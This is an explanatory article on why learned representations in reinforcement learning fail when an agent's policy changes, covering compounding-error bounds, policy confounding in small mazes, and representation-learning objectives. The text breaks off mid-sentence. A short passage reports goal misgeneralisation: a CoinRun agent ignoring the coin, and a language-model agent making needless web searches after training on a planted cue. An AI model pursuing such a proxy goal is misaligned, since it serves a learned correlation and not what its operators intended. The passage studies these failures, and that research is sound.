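# Why learned representations in reinforcement learning can fail when the policy changes, and what guarantees exist

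## How a change of policy changes the data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The agent might be a program that plays a game, steers a robot or recommends a treatment. In all but the smallest problems, it meets too many situations to learn about each one separately, so it learns a representation, which maps each situation to a vector of numbers (its features). It then uses these features to predict rewards or pick actions.

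The agent learns its features from the situations its past behaviour led it into. When its behaviour changes, it encounters different situations, and the features may no longer work well. They may assign the same vector to two situations that now require different actions. Even if the features distinguish the situations, small prediction errors may grow as the agent uses one estimate to compute another. Theoretical results bound how severe these failures can be, under assumptions about what the data contain and how the environment works.

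### Policies, returns and values

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability of each next state, a reward $R(s,a)$, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Its discounted return is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

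$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

A small example illustrates the definitions. A cart has three possible states, which are at a junction, on a road, and on a grass verge. Every run starts at the junction. The cart has two actions, turn and go straight. At the junction, turning leads to the road and going straight leads to the verge. On the road, going straight keeps the cart there and turning takes it to the verge. On the verge, turning takes it back to the road and going straight keeps it on the verge. The cart receives a reward of 1 for each step it begins on the road and 0 for every other step.

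An expert driver turns at the junction, goes straight on the road, and would turn if the cart were on the verge. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expert's return is $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$.

The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. For the expert, turning at the junction has value 9, and going straight has value 8.1 because the expert would steer back to the road one step later. Under a policy that always goes straight, going straight at the junction has value 0 because the cart never leaves the grass. The state, action and environment are the same in both cases, and only the later behaviour differs.

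Algorithms compute Q-functions with the Bellman operator, which takes any guess $f$ and replaces it with one step of real reward plus the discounted guess for the next state:

$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',\,a'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a' \mid s')\,f(s',a')$$

$Q^\pi$ is the only function that this operation leaves unchanged. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so repeating it from any starting guess converges on $Q^\pi$. If the guess starts at zero, the estimate for going straight on the road goes 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching its true value of 10. This convergence assumes that the algorithm can store a separate number for every state and action.

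The last definition is occupancy, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi[s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

The expert spends 10% of its discounted time turning at the junction and 90% going straight on the road. The other policy spends 10% of its time going straight at the junction and 90% going straight on the verge. Among the states the expert visits, the two policies disagree only at the junction, but their occupancies have no state-action pair in common. Measures of data coverage compare occupancies like these, either pair by pair (the concentrability coefficient) or by direction in feature space (feature coverage).

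### Encoders, heads and where the data come from

An agent that observes camera images needs a learned representation, unlike one with only three states to distinguish. In the common design, an encoder $\phi$ maps each state-action pair to a vector of $d$ numbers, and a simple head, often linear, turns the vector into a prediction such as $Q(s,a) \approx \phi(s,a)^\top \theta$, where $\theta$ holds the head's weights. The head's only input is this vector, so it cannot use any information the encoder discards.

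Suppose that road and verge look alike through the cart's camera, and that the encoder gives "go straight" the same vector in both. The head must then predict the same value for both. Fitting the head to the expert's runs makes that value 10, which is correct for the road, and the expert never visits the verge in those runs. For the policy that always goes straight, the true value on the verge is 0. Giving two states the same features when they need different predictions is called aliasing, and refitting the head cannot fix it.

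How soon an agent finds out that its representation fails under a new policy depends on where its data come from. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) distinguish three settings in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In the classic online setting, the agent updates its policy with data that policy has just collected. With a replay buffer, it stores experience from all its earlier policies and trains on the mixture. In offline learning, the agent trains on a fixed dataset collected by some behaviour policy and does not act in the environment until deployment.

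An online learner that strays onto the verge will have data from the verge in its next batch, so it can repair the features, although they always lag the policy by an update. If the buffer is large, the new visits may be only a small share of the encoder's training data. An offline learner gets no such visits. Levine and colleagues point out that to do better than the behaviour in its data, a learner has to act differently from it, so the gap arises even when the data are collected carefully. They add a subtler cause, which is that maximising predicted return tends to select actions whose value the model overestimates. These overestimates persist most easily where there are few data to correct them.

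### Which changes count as a shift

Policy-induced distribution shift is a change in the distribution of visited states caused by a change of policy in an unchanged environment. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) treat it as a separate problem from deployment conditions in which the dynamics, rewards or task have changed since data collection.

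Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) classify changes of that other sort in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They factor the joint probability of one step of interaction (state $s$, observation $o$, action $a$, next state $s'$, reward $r$) and define a distributional shift as any change in the mechanism behind one of the factors.

| What changes | Factor | In the cart example |
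|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $p(s_0)$ | Runs begin on the verge |
| Observation mechanism | $p(o \mid s)$ | A mechanic remounts the camera at another angle |
| Policy implementation | $p(a \mid s,o)$, learned parameters held fixed | An engineer compresses the network and some actions flip |
| Transition dynamics | $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | Ice makes the cart slide through its turns |
| Reward mechanism | $p(r \mid s,a,s')$ | The operator begins to pay for time on the verge |

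The effect on performance depends on which factor changes. In benchmark results that Wibowo and colleagues collected, a policy for a simulated running robot lost 84% of its return with noise added to its observations, and 34% with noise of the same nominal size added to its actions.

This table deliberately has no row for shifts that the learner causes by updating its own policy. Wibowo and colleagues compare the situation before and after a change for given policy parameters, so a parameter update doesn't count. They class the resulting change in visited states as a consequence of learning, along with the gap between an offline dataset and the policy learned from it. That rule is sensible if the aim is to make people state which part of the world their method is robust to. But it only settles what to call the change, and the cart that always goes straight still ends up on the grass. Levine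 and colleagues use "distributional shift" for exactly the case that the taxonomy leaves out. The longer name "policy-induced distribution shift" avoids confusion between the two uses.

If only the policy has changed, every recorded transition is still correct. For example, going straight on the road still keeps the cart on the road and earns a reward of 1. The data may, however, lack transitions that the new policy needs. If the road ices over, the environment itself has changed, and some of the old records are wrong.

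This comfort applies to states, however, and a learner with an encoder works with features. The average reward that goes with a given feature vector $z$ and action $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r \mid z, a] = \sum_{s} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s \mid z, a)\, R(s,a)$$

and the weights in that sum depend on the policy. With road and verge merged into one vector, going straight earns 1 on average in the expert's data and 0 under the policy that always goes straight. Seen through the features, the reward rule has changed, although nobody has touched the environment. A correlation that exists only because of the policy in force, and that a representation comes to rely on, goes by the name of policy confounding.

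### How small differences accumulate

This can matter even when the policy differs only slightly from the data. Suppose the policy departs from the recorded behaviour with probability 0.01 at each step. The chance of completing 100 steps without a departure is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, so the policy leaves the recorded trajectories in about 63% of 100-step episodes.

A policy can leave the recorded trajectories without leaving the recorded states. Jiang and Xie's example is an MDP with one state and two actions. If the behaviour policy picks actions at random, its chance of reproducing 20 particular actions in a row is below one in a million, but a moderate dataset still contains everything there is to know because there is only one state. The harm from a departure depends on whether it leads to states the data do not cover and whether the policy returns. If it never returns, the policy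 with the 1% departure rate spends an average of 37 of its 100 steps outside the recorded data, although 1% of 100 steps is only one.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out the worst case for behavioural cloning, in which a learner copies an expert from recorded demonstrations by ordinary supervised learning. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits at step $t$, and let $e$ be the average of $e_t$ over the $T$ steps.

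The bound follows from running the expert $\pi^*$ and the learner $\hat\pi$ side by side, with the same start and the same chance events. Until the learner's first mistake the two are in the same states, so the first mistake falls at step $t$ with probability at most $e_t$. From that step on, the training error gives no information about what the learner does, and each of the $T-t+1$ steps left can cost up to 1 more than the expert's. Adding up over the possible times of the first mistake gives

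$$C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; eT^2$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can occur, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is $eT(T+1)/2$, which is about half as large but still quadratic.

The quadratic growth can occur, as in a three-state example from *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, a Harvard lecture (Janson, 2024), which has the same structure as the cart example. Suppose the learner goes straight at the junction with probability $eT$, turns otherwise, and goes straight everywhere else. The junction is one of the expert's $T$ steps, so the learner's average error on the expert's states is $e$. On the verge, which the expert never reaches, the learner goes straight and stays on the grass to the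 end. Its expected loss is $eT(T-1)$. With $T = 100$ and $e = 0.001$, the learner agrees with the expert on 99.9% of the expert's steps, but it misses the road in one run out of ten and loses, on average, 9.9 of the 99 points available.

Supervised learning has no such term because a model's predictions do not affect its later inputs. An image classifier with error rate $e$ therefore makes about $eT$ mistakes on $T$ images. For the same reason, its error rate on a held-out test set is a fair estimate of its error rate in use. With 10,000 held-out examples, the measured error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% probability, by the standard inequality that Jiang and Xie quote. The cart's learner would pass such a test on the expert's data and still drive onto the grass.

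An expert can teach the learner what to do on the verge. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the learner drives, the expert labels the states it reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. If the learner's error rate is $e$ in the states it visits, it loses at most $uTe$ more points than the expert, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In the cart example $u$ is 1, because the expert is back on the road one step later, so the same 0.001 error rate now loses at most 0.1 points. If the verge were a cliff, $u$ would be of order $T$ and the bound would be quadratic again. DAgger also needs an expert during training, which an offline dataset does not provide.

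The $T^2$ term is an upper bound for problems with discrete actions, and in some of them a suitable training loss removes the dependence on $T$ entirely. For continuous actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error in execution can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the number of steps. This holds even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system damps out disturbances by itself. Their proof uses two possible systems that a learner cannot distinguish from the few demonstrations available, each with an expert whose corrections would destabilise the other system. A learner that imitates well on the data must therefore destabilise one of the two. The result applies to any algorithm that learns a smooth, deterministic policy from expert data alone, including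 offline reinforcement learning. It does not hold when the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough, and plain behavioural cloning then does well.

Compounding error is still a practical concern in robotics. Almost all large robot policies now predict a chunk of several actions and carry out part or all of it before they use a new observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that chunking reduces compounding error. But on a benchmark of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, a policy that acts at every step on an observation several steps old did as well as a chunking policy or better. They also credit chunking with capturing the delay in human demonstrators' reactions and with an effect like averaging over several models, so its success doesn't show how much compounding error alone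 hurts performance.

All these bounds start from an error rate on some set of states and assume the worst elsewhere. How large the error actually is elsewhere depends on the representation. The features may not distinguish the states that matter under the new policy. If an encoder merges road and verge, no head on top of it can tell them apart. Even if the features do distinguish those states, the error may not stay bounded, and an agent that learns values runs a risk that a pure imitator does not. It computes its estimate for one state from its own estimate for the next, so a wrong value on the verge spreads back to the junction, where the agent decides which way to go.

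## Features that are correct only under the policy that produced them

In the cart example, the encoder merged road and verge because they look alike through the camera. Training can also merge states that the agent could tell apart, because an agent that has settled on good behaviour no longer needs all the information it used to find that behaviour. This is how policy confounding arises. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) named and formally defined it in *Bad Habits*, and built three small mazes in which it occurs.

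### The Frozen T-Maze

The Frozen T-Maze is a small grid that the agent crosses from left to right. A green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals at the far end is correct. The reward is +1 for reaching the correct goal, -1 for reaching the wrong one, and -0.1 for every step. The agent sees its location at every step, but it sees the signal only at the start and has to remember it.

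An agent that moves at random needs to remember the signal, because it may be in any cell after either one. Now suppose the agent has learned a shortest route to each goal. After a green signal it moves up and follows the upper path to the green goal, and after a purple signal it moves down and follows the lower path to the purple goal. From the first move on, the signal can be inferred from the agent's location, so the agent can forget the signal, choose its moves from its location alone and still collect the full reward. This works only if the two routes share no cell after the start. The maze has other shortest routes, and where two of them overlapped, the agent would still need to remember the signal.

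Suau and colleagues then put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slide from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that saw the green signal goes up, slides down, and lands in a cell it had previously reached only after seeing purple. If it chooses its actions by location alone, it continues to the purple goal and receives −1. An agent that still remembered the signal could head for the green goal instead.

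The first agent lacks out-of-trajectory generalisation, the ability to act correctly on other trajectories through the same environment. Strictly, ice changes the transition rule, so Wibowo and colleagues would class it as a change of environment. But here it only moves the agent to the other path, which the agent could have reached by its own moves in the original maze. After the slide, everything relevant to acting correctly is the same as in training.

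### Representations that hold everywhere, and on one policy's path

Suau and colleagues define the phenomenon for states described as lists of observation variables. In the maze, the list is the whole history of locations, signals and actions. A representation $\Phi$ keeps some of these variables and drops the others. The encoder in the previous section is more general because it may compute any vector, but a neural network in effect drops a variable when its output stops depending on that input.

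A representation is Markov if what it keeps is enough to predict the reward and the next represented state. For every state $s$, next state $s'$ and action $a$, it must satisfy

$$R(s,a) = R(\Phi(s),a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{\tilde s:\,\Phi(\tilde s)=\Phi(s')} P(\tilde s \mid s,a) = \Pr(\Phi(s') \mid \Phi(s), a)$$

The first equation requires all states that $\Phi$ merges to give the same reward for the same action. The second requires them to lead to each merged group of next states with the same probability. In the maze, the initial signal and the current location together form a Markov representation. It is also minimal, meaning that it stops being Markov if either is dropped. Location alone fails the first equation at the goals, where the reward depends on the signal.

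The weaker version, which Suau and colleagues call $\pi$-Markov, requires the same two equations to hold only in the states that a policy $\pi$ visits and for the actions it takes there. A $\pi$-Markov representation is $\pi$-minimal if it cannot drop any more variables and stay $\pi$-Markov. Under the optimal policy above, location alone is $\pi$-minimal from the first move on. If a policy never leaves the start, the representation can drop every variable, because the agent stays in one place and receives the same reward each time. A $\pi$-Markov representation never needs more variables than a minimal Markov one, because its equations have to hold in the same states or fewer. The cart's merged vector for road and verge is $\pi$-Markov under the expert's policy, because the expert never visits the verge.

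### Observing a location and setting it

The trained agent always receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the green goal. If we placed it there ourselves, the reward would be 1 or −1, depending on the signal. Causal inference uses the do-operator to distinguish this kind of intervention from observation. The notation $\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s))$ means fixing the variables that the representation keeps while letting the dropped ones take any possible values, including combinations that the policy never produces.

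A policy $\pi$ confounds a representation if, for some states and some action, observing and setting give different answers:

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a) \quad\text{or}\quad \Pr\nolimits^\pi(\Phi(s') \mid \Phi(s),a) \neq \Pr\nolimits^\pi(\Phi(s') \mid \mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

In statistics, a confounder is something that influences two quantities and so makes them correlate without either causing the other. The policy is a confounder here because it influences both earlier and later observations.

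In their main theorem, Suau and colleagues prove that a policy $\pi$ confounds any representation that is $\pi$-Markov but keeps only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation. If $\pi$ did not confound it, observing the kept variables and setting them would give the same predictions, so those predictions would hold in every state that has the same values for those variables, whether or not $\pi$ visits it. The representation would then be Markov, which is impossible because it keeps only part of a minimal set of variables.

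The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so it shows only that a representation that drops needed variables must be wrong somewhere, however well it works on the policy's path. Whether training produces such a representation, and how much reward the agent then loses, are empirical questions. The $\pi$-Markov condition must also hold exactly. If the agent takes a random action once in a thousand steps, it will sometimes be on the lower path after a green signal, so location alone is no longer $\pi$-Markov and the theorem does not apply. A network may still ignore the signal, because such rare visits have little weight in its training loss.

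A policy can also make useless variables look useful. In another of Suau and colleagues' examples, the start and the optimal route are fixed, so the number of elapsed steps determines where the agent is. A representation that keeps only this number is $\pi$-Markov, although the number is irrelevant to the task once the agent leaves the route. The example follows a finding by Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, that game-playing agents used the on-screen timer and background clouds as cues for their actions.

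All of this concerns one fixed policy, but the same problem can occur between two updates during training. *Deep SPI* (2025) calls this a confounding policy update.

### Key2Door and Diversion

In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key near the left end of a corridor and then open a door at the right end. It sees its location but not whether it holds the key, so in general it must remember where it has been. During training, every episode starts at the left end. An agent that goes directly to the key and then the door always has the key by the time it is well along the corridor, so it can infer from its location that it has the key. In the evaluation version, the episode starts in the second-to-last cell. The agent should go back for the key, but an agent that relies on location heads for the door without it.

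Both mazes require memory, but the problem can also arise without hidden information, as in Diversion. There the agent observes its exact position as eight binary digits, seven for the column and one for the row. The best route stays in the top row, so the row digit never changes along it and the agent can choose every action by column alone. During evaluation, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row, where the correct actions differ. The agent still observes the row digit, but its policy may no longer use it.

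### What the experiments found

Suau and colleagues trained agents in all three mazes with two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep Q-network (DQN), and averaged results over 10 random seeds. PPO updates a policy using only data that the current policy collected, while DQN learns a Q-function from a replay buffer.

At first, PPO's return rose in both the training and the evaluation versions of the mazes. Once the agents committed to a route, their evaluation return fell, while their training return stayed high. DQN's return stayed optimal in both versions long after its agents had converged. The early rise in PPO's evaluation return means that its agents could cope with the altered mazes and then lost the ability, rather than never having learned to use the signal.

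A direct test on the Frozen T-Maze supports this reading. The researchers took the stack of past observations that a PPO agent receives, switched the signal in it from green to purple, and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a strong effect near the end of the upper path. The effect there was weaker after 30,000 steps and gone after 100,000, when the signal affected the agent's actions only at the start. Because the test measures only the policy's output, it doesn't show whether the signal has gone from the network's internal features or only the last layers ignore it. In the second case, refitting the head could restore the lost behaviour.

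PPO and DQN differ in more than the age of their data, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. Changing only the size of DQN's buffer comes closer. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN's evaluation return held steady with a buffer of 100,000 experiences but declined with one of 10,000. The buffer discards the oldest experience first, and exploration stopped after 20,000 steps, so the small buffer had lost all its exploratory data by step 30,000, while the large one would keep some until step 120,000. By this arithmetic, a large buffer only delays the loss of varied data. When 10% of DQN's actions stayed random throughout training, it generalised even with the small buffer.

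*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also found that more varied exploration and replay improve generalisation, and that the improvement likely comes from the learned features.

For PPO, Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones. This prevented the decline in the Frozen T-Maze and helped in Diversion, but random actions did not help in Key2Door. The reason may be that they rarely bring the agent to the door without the key, which is the situation it needs to learn about. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) analyses a version of Key2Door in which the agent has two actions, left and right, and can see whether it has the key. When 20% of a perfect agent's actions are replaced at random, it still takes the best action 90% of the time and has the key on about 99.9% of its visits to the cell beside the door.

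### Evidence from larger environments

Suau and colleagues designed their mazes to expose policy confounding, and they leave open how far it occurs in realistic settings. They cite earlier experiments in which agents trained on harder tasks failed outside their usual trajectories. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh ran the most extensive of these, a kind of relay race with simulated walking robots, in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023).

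The researchers trained 10 agents with each algorithm on each robot. One agent started a run, and a second, independently trained agent took over the same robot partway through. The researchers took the handover states only from the first agent's best runs, and that agent could almost always carry on from them, so the states were recoverable. A run failed if the simulator ended it, for instance because the robot had fallen. SAC (soft actor-critic), one of the algorithms, learns from a replay buffer and has a built-in incentive to vary its actions.

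| Robot | PPO, own states | PPO, another PPO agent's states | SAC, own states | SAC, another SAC agent's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The robot, physics, task and training algorithm are the same before and after the handover. Only the policy that produced the state differs. Lan and colleagues observed that each agent holds the humanoid's upper body in its own fixed posture and has to correct another agent's posture before it can run. The four-legged Ant is much harder to tip over, which probably explains its low failure rates. SAC failed on more than a third of the humanoid's handovers despite using a replay buffer, which makes DQN's good results less reassuring.

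Lan and colleagues varied the starting states by beginning some training episodes from states that the agent had visited earlier in training, favoring those it now rated poorly. With the same total number of training steps, this cut SAC's failure rate on other SAC agents' humanoid states from 38.0% to 5.8%. Starting from the states of a single other agent did not work as well, and in the humanoid it raised the failure rate to 55.7%, perhaps because the learner overfitted to that agent's behavior. With 16 other agents, the rate was 13.2%.

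These failures show poor out-of-trajectory generalisation in a harder task, but not that policy confounding caused it. Suau and colleagues regard the relay result as a simple form of policy confounding, in which the agent relies on features of its own posture. But a network that uses every variable could also fail in an unfamiliar posture because it extrapolates badly. Lan and colleagues measured falls but did not test which variables the agents ignored, whereas the signal-switching test in the maze did.

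The same ambiguity affects work on learned models of the environment. MuZero, a game-playing algorithm, encodes the observation and plans by predicting future rewards and values from that encoding. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) compared these predictions with the true outcomes in two control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The less likely MuZero's own policy was to take a sequence of actions, the larger the error in that sequence's predicted value. In the two control tasks, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the agent's later policies. The difference was less clear in Breakout, where they looked only 5 steps ahead instead of 10. When they removed the learned policy's guidance from the search, planning with the model failed completely in two of the three environments. The encoding and the predictions made from it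 were evidently fitted to a particular policy, but the study does not show whether the errors arose because the encoder had discarded information or because the predictions lacked data.

*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing et al., 2026) found that drone-racing policies trained on a single track had in effect memorised one trajectory. Adding a gate on the path such a policy already flew made it crash, even though that path still passed through every gate. Single-track policies completed none of the unseen tracks, while a policy trained on many tracks completed 69.8%. A new gate changes the environment as well as the observations, so this is not a pure test of other trajectories through the same environment.

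### Advantages as a partial remedy

PPO belongs to a family of methods that make an action more or less likely in proportion to a weight. The weight can be the action's Q-value, but most implementations use the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average value of the state, because it makes updates less noisy. Suau argues that using the advantage also counteracts policy confounding.

Suppose the value estimate uses a representation $\Phi$ that merges several states. The average then runs over all the merged states and their actions, weighted by how often the policy visits them. Let $p$ be the share of those visits that belongs to one particular pair $(s,a)$, and let $\tilde Q$ be the weighted average Q-value of the other pairs. The average value is $pQ^\pi(s,a) + (1-p)\tilde Q$, so subtracting it from $Q^\pi(s,a)$ gives

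$$A_\Phi^\pi(s,a) = (1-p)\left(Q^\pi(s,a) - \tilde Q\right)$$

The more common a pair is among those that $\Phi$ merges, the smaller its weight. Suau worked this out for the cell beside the door in Key2Door, with a representation that keeps only location:

| Probability of taking the best action | Chance of having the key in this cell | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
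|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The Q-values of these two moves stay at 1 and 0 in every row. An agent trained on Q-values therefore strengthens its habit of moving right each time it arrives with the key, and moving right without the key does nothing to weaken that habit. With advantages, moving right with the key soon contributes almost nothing, while the rare mistake of moving right without it produces a strong correction. By the last row, that mistake almost never appears in the data, so most of the benefit must come from corrections earlier in training, or from moving right with the key no longer strengthening the habit.

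Q-values and advantages give the same update when averaged over unlimited data. They differ in practice because real batches are small and may contain only one of the states that the representation merges. The formula also requires the Q-value to reflect the full state, which it does when the algorithm estimates it at least partly from the rewards that followed. If a network estimates the Q-value from the same representation, the result no longer holds in this form.

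Suau tested the idea in the same three environments, again with 10 seeds, using PPO and a simpler method, REINFORCE. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and evaluation versions, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly in evaluation. In the earlier experiments, PPO had failed even though it used advantages by default. Suau attributes this to most PPO implementations rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes the effect of the factor $1-p$. Consistent with this, PPO failed the Key2Door evaluation when Suau turned rescaling on. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

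More varied routes could also explain the Frozen T-Maze results. Agents trained on Q-values settled on one route for each signal, while agents trained on advantages kept using several. This variety would weaken the link between location and signal even without reweighting, and the experiments do not separate the two effects. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments and notes that advantages do not guarantee a representation free of confounding.

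### How goal misgeneralisation differs

The agent that slides on the ice and walks to the purple goal is competent but pursues the wrong goal, which also describes goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

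The correlation has a different source in each case. In the Frozen T-Maze, location and signal become linked only when the agent adopts its routes, and moving at random breaks the link. In CoinRun, the designers put the coin at the end of every training level, so more exploration of the same levels would not separate the two, but changing the levels does. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) likewise attributes the problem to training environments where similar behaviour earns reward under both a proxy goal and the intended goal.

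Correlations in the training data can affect language-model agents too. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on mathematics problems and on factual questions that it could usually answer with web search. They added a tag resembling a web-index label to the factual questions only. Adding the tag to grade-school mathematics problems later raised the rate of needless searches by 39 percentage points. The researchers planted the correlation, so this is not policy confounding, although the resulting habit looks similar.

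Key2Door falls between the two. Under the optimal policy, location indicates whether the agent has the key, which fits the definition of policy confounding. But even an agent that moves left or right at random has the key on 83% of its visits to the cell beside the door, because every training episode starts near the key. Much of the correlation therefore comes from the environment's fixed starting point. Starting some episodes near the door would break the correlation directly, much as Lan and colleagues' varied starting states did for the walking robots.

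## How the training objective ties features to the data

Features can depend on the policy even when the data contain no misleading correlation. An encoder has a limited number of dimensions, and the training loss is an average over the data, so the loss is lowest when those dimensions represent common states well. States that the behaviour policy seldom visits may have features that are useless for prediction, and a new policy may spend much of its time in those states.

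### How a rare state drops out

Suppose an environment has three states, and an encoder with a linear head has to identify which one the agent is in. The target $y(s)$ is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the current state and 0 in the other two. The three states make up shares $\rho(s)$ of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 of the data, and the loss is

$$L = \sum_s \rho(s)\,\lVert y(s) - W^\top \phi(s)\rVert^2$$

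The loss can reach zero with three feature dimensions, but not with two. The best two-dimensional solution gives one dimension to each of the common states and the zero vector to the third. The squared error in the third state is then 1, but with a share of 0.01 that state adds only 0.01 to the loss. Leaving out the second state instead would add 0.49.

A new policy that spends half its time in the third state has a loss of 0.50 with these features, fifty times the loss on the data. If it splits the other half evenly between the first two states, features fitted to its own visits would have a loss of only 0.25. Refitting the head does not help, because the features map the third state to the zero vector, for which a linear head outputs zero whatever its weights. More data from the old policy does not help either, because the share of visits to each state stays the same.

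*Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for any table of prediction targets, the best $d$ features under squared loss span the $d$ directions that account for the most variation in the targets when each state is weighted by its share of the data. This result assumes an encoder that can assign any vector to any state. A neural network shares parameters between states, so its features for a rare state also depend on which common states resemble it.

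How much worse the loss gets depends on how far the new policy's visits depart from the data. Nachum and Yang (2021), in *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation with Contrastive Fourier Features*, bound the loss of return when an agent imitates a target policy on top of features learned from other data. The part of their bound that comes from the features is the root-mean-square prediction error on the data, times some constants and the factor

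$$1 + \sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_s \frac{d^\pi(s)^2}{\rho(s)} - 1$$

where $d^\pi(s)$ is the share of time that the target policy spends in state $s$. For the policy above, the factor is 5.9. The root-mean-square error on the data is 0.1, so the average error under the new policy can be at most 0.59, and it is in fact 0.50. The bound requires the data to include every state that the target policy visits. If the third state's share were zero, any features at all would be equally good for it as far as the loss is concerned.

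### Objectives whose target depends on one policy

The data distribution weights all these losses. In many of them, the policy also determines what the features have to predict. For example, suppose two rooms each have a left door and a right door. Both left doors open onto the same hall, but one right door leads to a prize and the other to a pit. An agent that always goes left does not need to distinguish the rooms.

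Value prediction is the simplest case. A single feature, the value itself, is enough to predict the value $V^\pi(s)$ of each state under one policy and one reward. The two rooms have the same value under the policy that goes left, so they can share a feature. A network that predicts a Q-value for each door would have to separate the rooms, but it could learn to do so only from data on the right doors.

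The successor representation describes a state by the discounted number of future visits to every other state. Let $P^\pi$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to the next when the agent follows $\pi$. The table of expected visits is

$$M^\pi = (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1}$$

and multiplying it by any vector of state rewards gives the values under $\pi$. It therefore serves every reward but only one policy. In the example, the rows for the two rooms differ only in the entry that counts the current visit, and a compressed version of the table can easily lose that difference.

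Spectral features compress the table by keeping the leading eigenvectors of $P^\pi$, which are also eigenvectors of $M^\pi$. An eigenvector $v$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies

$$\lambda\, v(s) = \sum_{s'} P^\pi(s,s')\, v(s')$$

Both rooms always lead to the hall, so the right-hand side of the equation is the same for both. Every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue therefore has the same entry for both rooms. A policy that sometimes went right would have a different matrix, whose eigenvectors could have different entries for the two rooms.

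Methods that never compute an eigenvector can arrive at similar features. In self-prediction, the encoder learns by predicting its own features at the next step. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho,\; s' \sim P^\pi(\cdot \mid s)} \lVert K^\top \phi(s) - \phi(s') \rVert^2$$

where the matrix $K$ is the predictor. An encoder that gives every state the same vector has zero loss, so it seems that training should end there. Tang and colleagues proved that it does not if the predictor is always optimal for the current features and the update treats $\phi(s')$ as a fixed target. The feature dimensions then keep their lengths and the angles between them. This stops the dimensions from merging with one another, but two states can still receive the same vector.

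They also showed what training improves. If $\Phi$ is the table of all states' features, the quantity

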